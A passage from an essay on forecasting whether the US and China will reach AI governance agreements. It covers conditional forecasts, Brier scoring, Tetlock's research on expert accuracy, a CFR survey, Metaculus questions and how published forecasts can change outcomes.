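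The most damaging objection to this view is that nothing could show it to be wrong. Its supporters could say that governments had decided well if an agreement worked, and that they had decided badly if it failed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who explains the result only afterwards. Supporters can avoid it by naming the conditions in advance and giving a probability for each case.

### Turning "it depends" into a forecast

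Suppose a forecaster asks whether, by the end of 2030, the United States and China will have an agreement that lets each inspect the other's data centres. She names two conditions to check at the end of 2028: whether the two countries have held a joint trial of verification methods, and whether AI has caused a major disaster. Her forecasts, which are invented for illustration, are:

| | Major disaster | No major disaster |
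|---|---|---|
| **Joint trial** | 40% | 25% |
| **No joint trial** | 15% | 3% |

If each condition has an independent 20 per cent chance of being met, the overall chance of an agreement is about 10 per cent. But she thinks an agreement is about eight times as likely after a joint trial as without one, even if no disaster happens. A person can therefore think an agreement is much more likely if the conditions are met and still expect there to be none.

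A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose there is a trial, no disaster and no agreement. The forecaster scores 0.0625, and a pessimist who said 3 per cent in every case does better, with 0.0009. If there is an agreement instead, she scores about 0.56 and the pessimist about 0.94.

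One result proves little, but forecasters could ask similar questions about dozens of smaller agreements, such as those on incident reports or shared tests. If agreements were no more common after joint trials than without them, that would be evidence against the conditional view. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that the trials caused the agreements, though, because governments that hold a trial may already be inclined to agree.

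Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how the Georgetown research centre CSET broke down three scenarios for US–Chinese relations into measures that forecasters could soon check, such as the level of trade and the size of Pentagon AI grants. Early forecasts pointed to rising tension, and tension has since risen. Reuters reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which offers an early test for AI agreements. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the two governments will publish a text on human control of military AI by the end of the year.

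### How good are political forecasts?

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question asked whether something, such as a country's defence spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers the same chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

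A simple rule of that kind would predict more declarations, dialogues and voluntary promises on AI, and no binding limits on frontier development. This favours the pessimists for the next year or two. But anyone who calls a treaty impossible or inevitable is making the sort of claim that Tetlock's experts often got wrong.

Some people forecast well over short periods. American intelligence agencies funded a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which Philip Tetlock's best volunteers were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. But Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

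Nuclear proliferation is a partial exception. Tetlock and colleagues later checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023). Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Nuclear programmes take many years, so experts can follow their progress.

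AI is advancing quickly, and forecasters have already underestimated some of its progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). It reached that level in July 2025. Choosing better experts would solve only part of the problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their AI forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

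### What forecasters expect

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026. The 362 respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. The top of the scale meant that "all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms", and the bottom meant that each has its own competing framework. More than 80 per cent chose the fragmented half, and the median score was 29 out of 100.

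In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, more than 70 per cent of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. A binding treaty would do so almost by definition. The answer about the accident is more informative, since only 9 per cent expected an accident to make little difference. But the questionnaire specified an accident "with international repercussions", which many accidents would not have.

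The respondents were members of CFR or of institutes linked to it, and Brandt and Segal don't claim that the sample represents anyone else. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older. Only 39 per cent rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. The respondents rated coherence, which differs from effectiveness because governments could all follow the same weak rules.

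Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks about agreements more directly. Users estimate when the US and China will have signed a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*) and when both will be party to one (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). The table also includes a question about limits on frontier development, which Metaculus listed in June 2026, and *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*.

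| Key wording | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", "signed by the US and China" | 22 January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| Both countries "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | 4 July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | 4 June 2026 | 9% |
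| "New international organization focused on AI safety", with at least three G7 countries, before 2029 | 19 July 2026 | 35% |

The first two rows describe nearly the same event, but one forecast is almost twice the other. A country can sign a treaty without ratifying it, which explains some of the gap. The rest may be noise, because only 19 people had answered the first question. By 11 August 2025, the second question's forecasts had fallen to 16 per cent for 2030 and 25 per cent for 2035, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

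These forecasts predate the September agreement on an incident channel. That agreement would not count as a limit on development, so forecasters have little reason to raise the 9 per cent by much. A new safety organisation is a weaker test, because three G7 countries could set one up without the United States or China.

### When a forecast changes the result

Predictions about AI governance can affect the outcome, just as predicting that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. Officials who expect AI talks to fail may send junior staff, spend little on verification research and prepare for an AI race. When their rivals notice, failure becomes more likely.

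In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be accurate if people react to it gradually, because at least one number will come true after they have reacted. There may be more than one such number. Suppose governments react to a published forecast of an AI agreement like this:

| Published forecast | Chance of agreement after governments react |
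|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

Here forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 per cent would all be accurate, so a forecaster who wanted only to be right would have no reason to prefer one. A Metaculus forecast probably has only a tiny real effect, since few officials are likely to base policy on it. The expectations that officials in Washington and Beijing have of each other matter much more.

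Exaggerating the chance of success can hurt a government that believes the exaggeration. In the assurance game, suppose the real chance that a rival will show restraint is 50 per cent, but advisers persuade a government that it is 80 per cent. The government restrains itself and gets an average payoff of 2, when racing would have brought it 2.5. If both governments believed the exaggeration, both would show restraint and it would come true. However, each has its own intelligence agencies, and a government that caught its advisers or its rival inflating the odds would trust the next estimate less. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even shared optimism wouldn't help.

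Pessimism can help. Kennedy meant his forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear powers as a warning and hoped it would prove wrong. Optimism can make governments complacent, because a country that expects an agreement anyway may leave the hard work to others.

Governments can raise expectations honestly by giving each other better evidence, for example by accepting inspectors. A low forecast is also a poor reason to stop trying, because an effort's value depends on how much it changes the odds. If preparations cost $1 million and raise the chance of an agreement worth $100 million from 9 to 11 per cent, the average gain is $2 million, twice the cost, even though the agreement will probably still fail.
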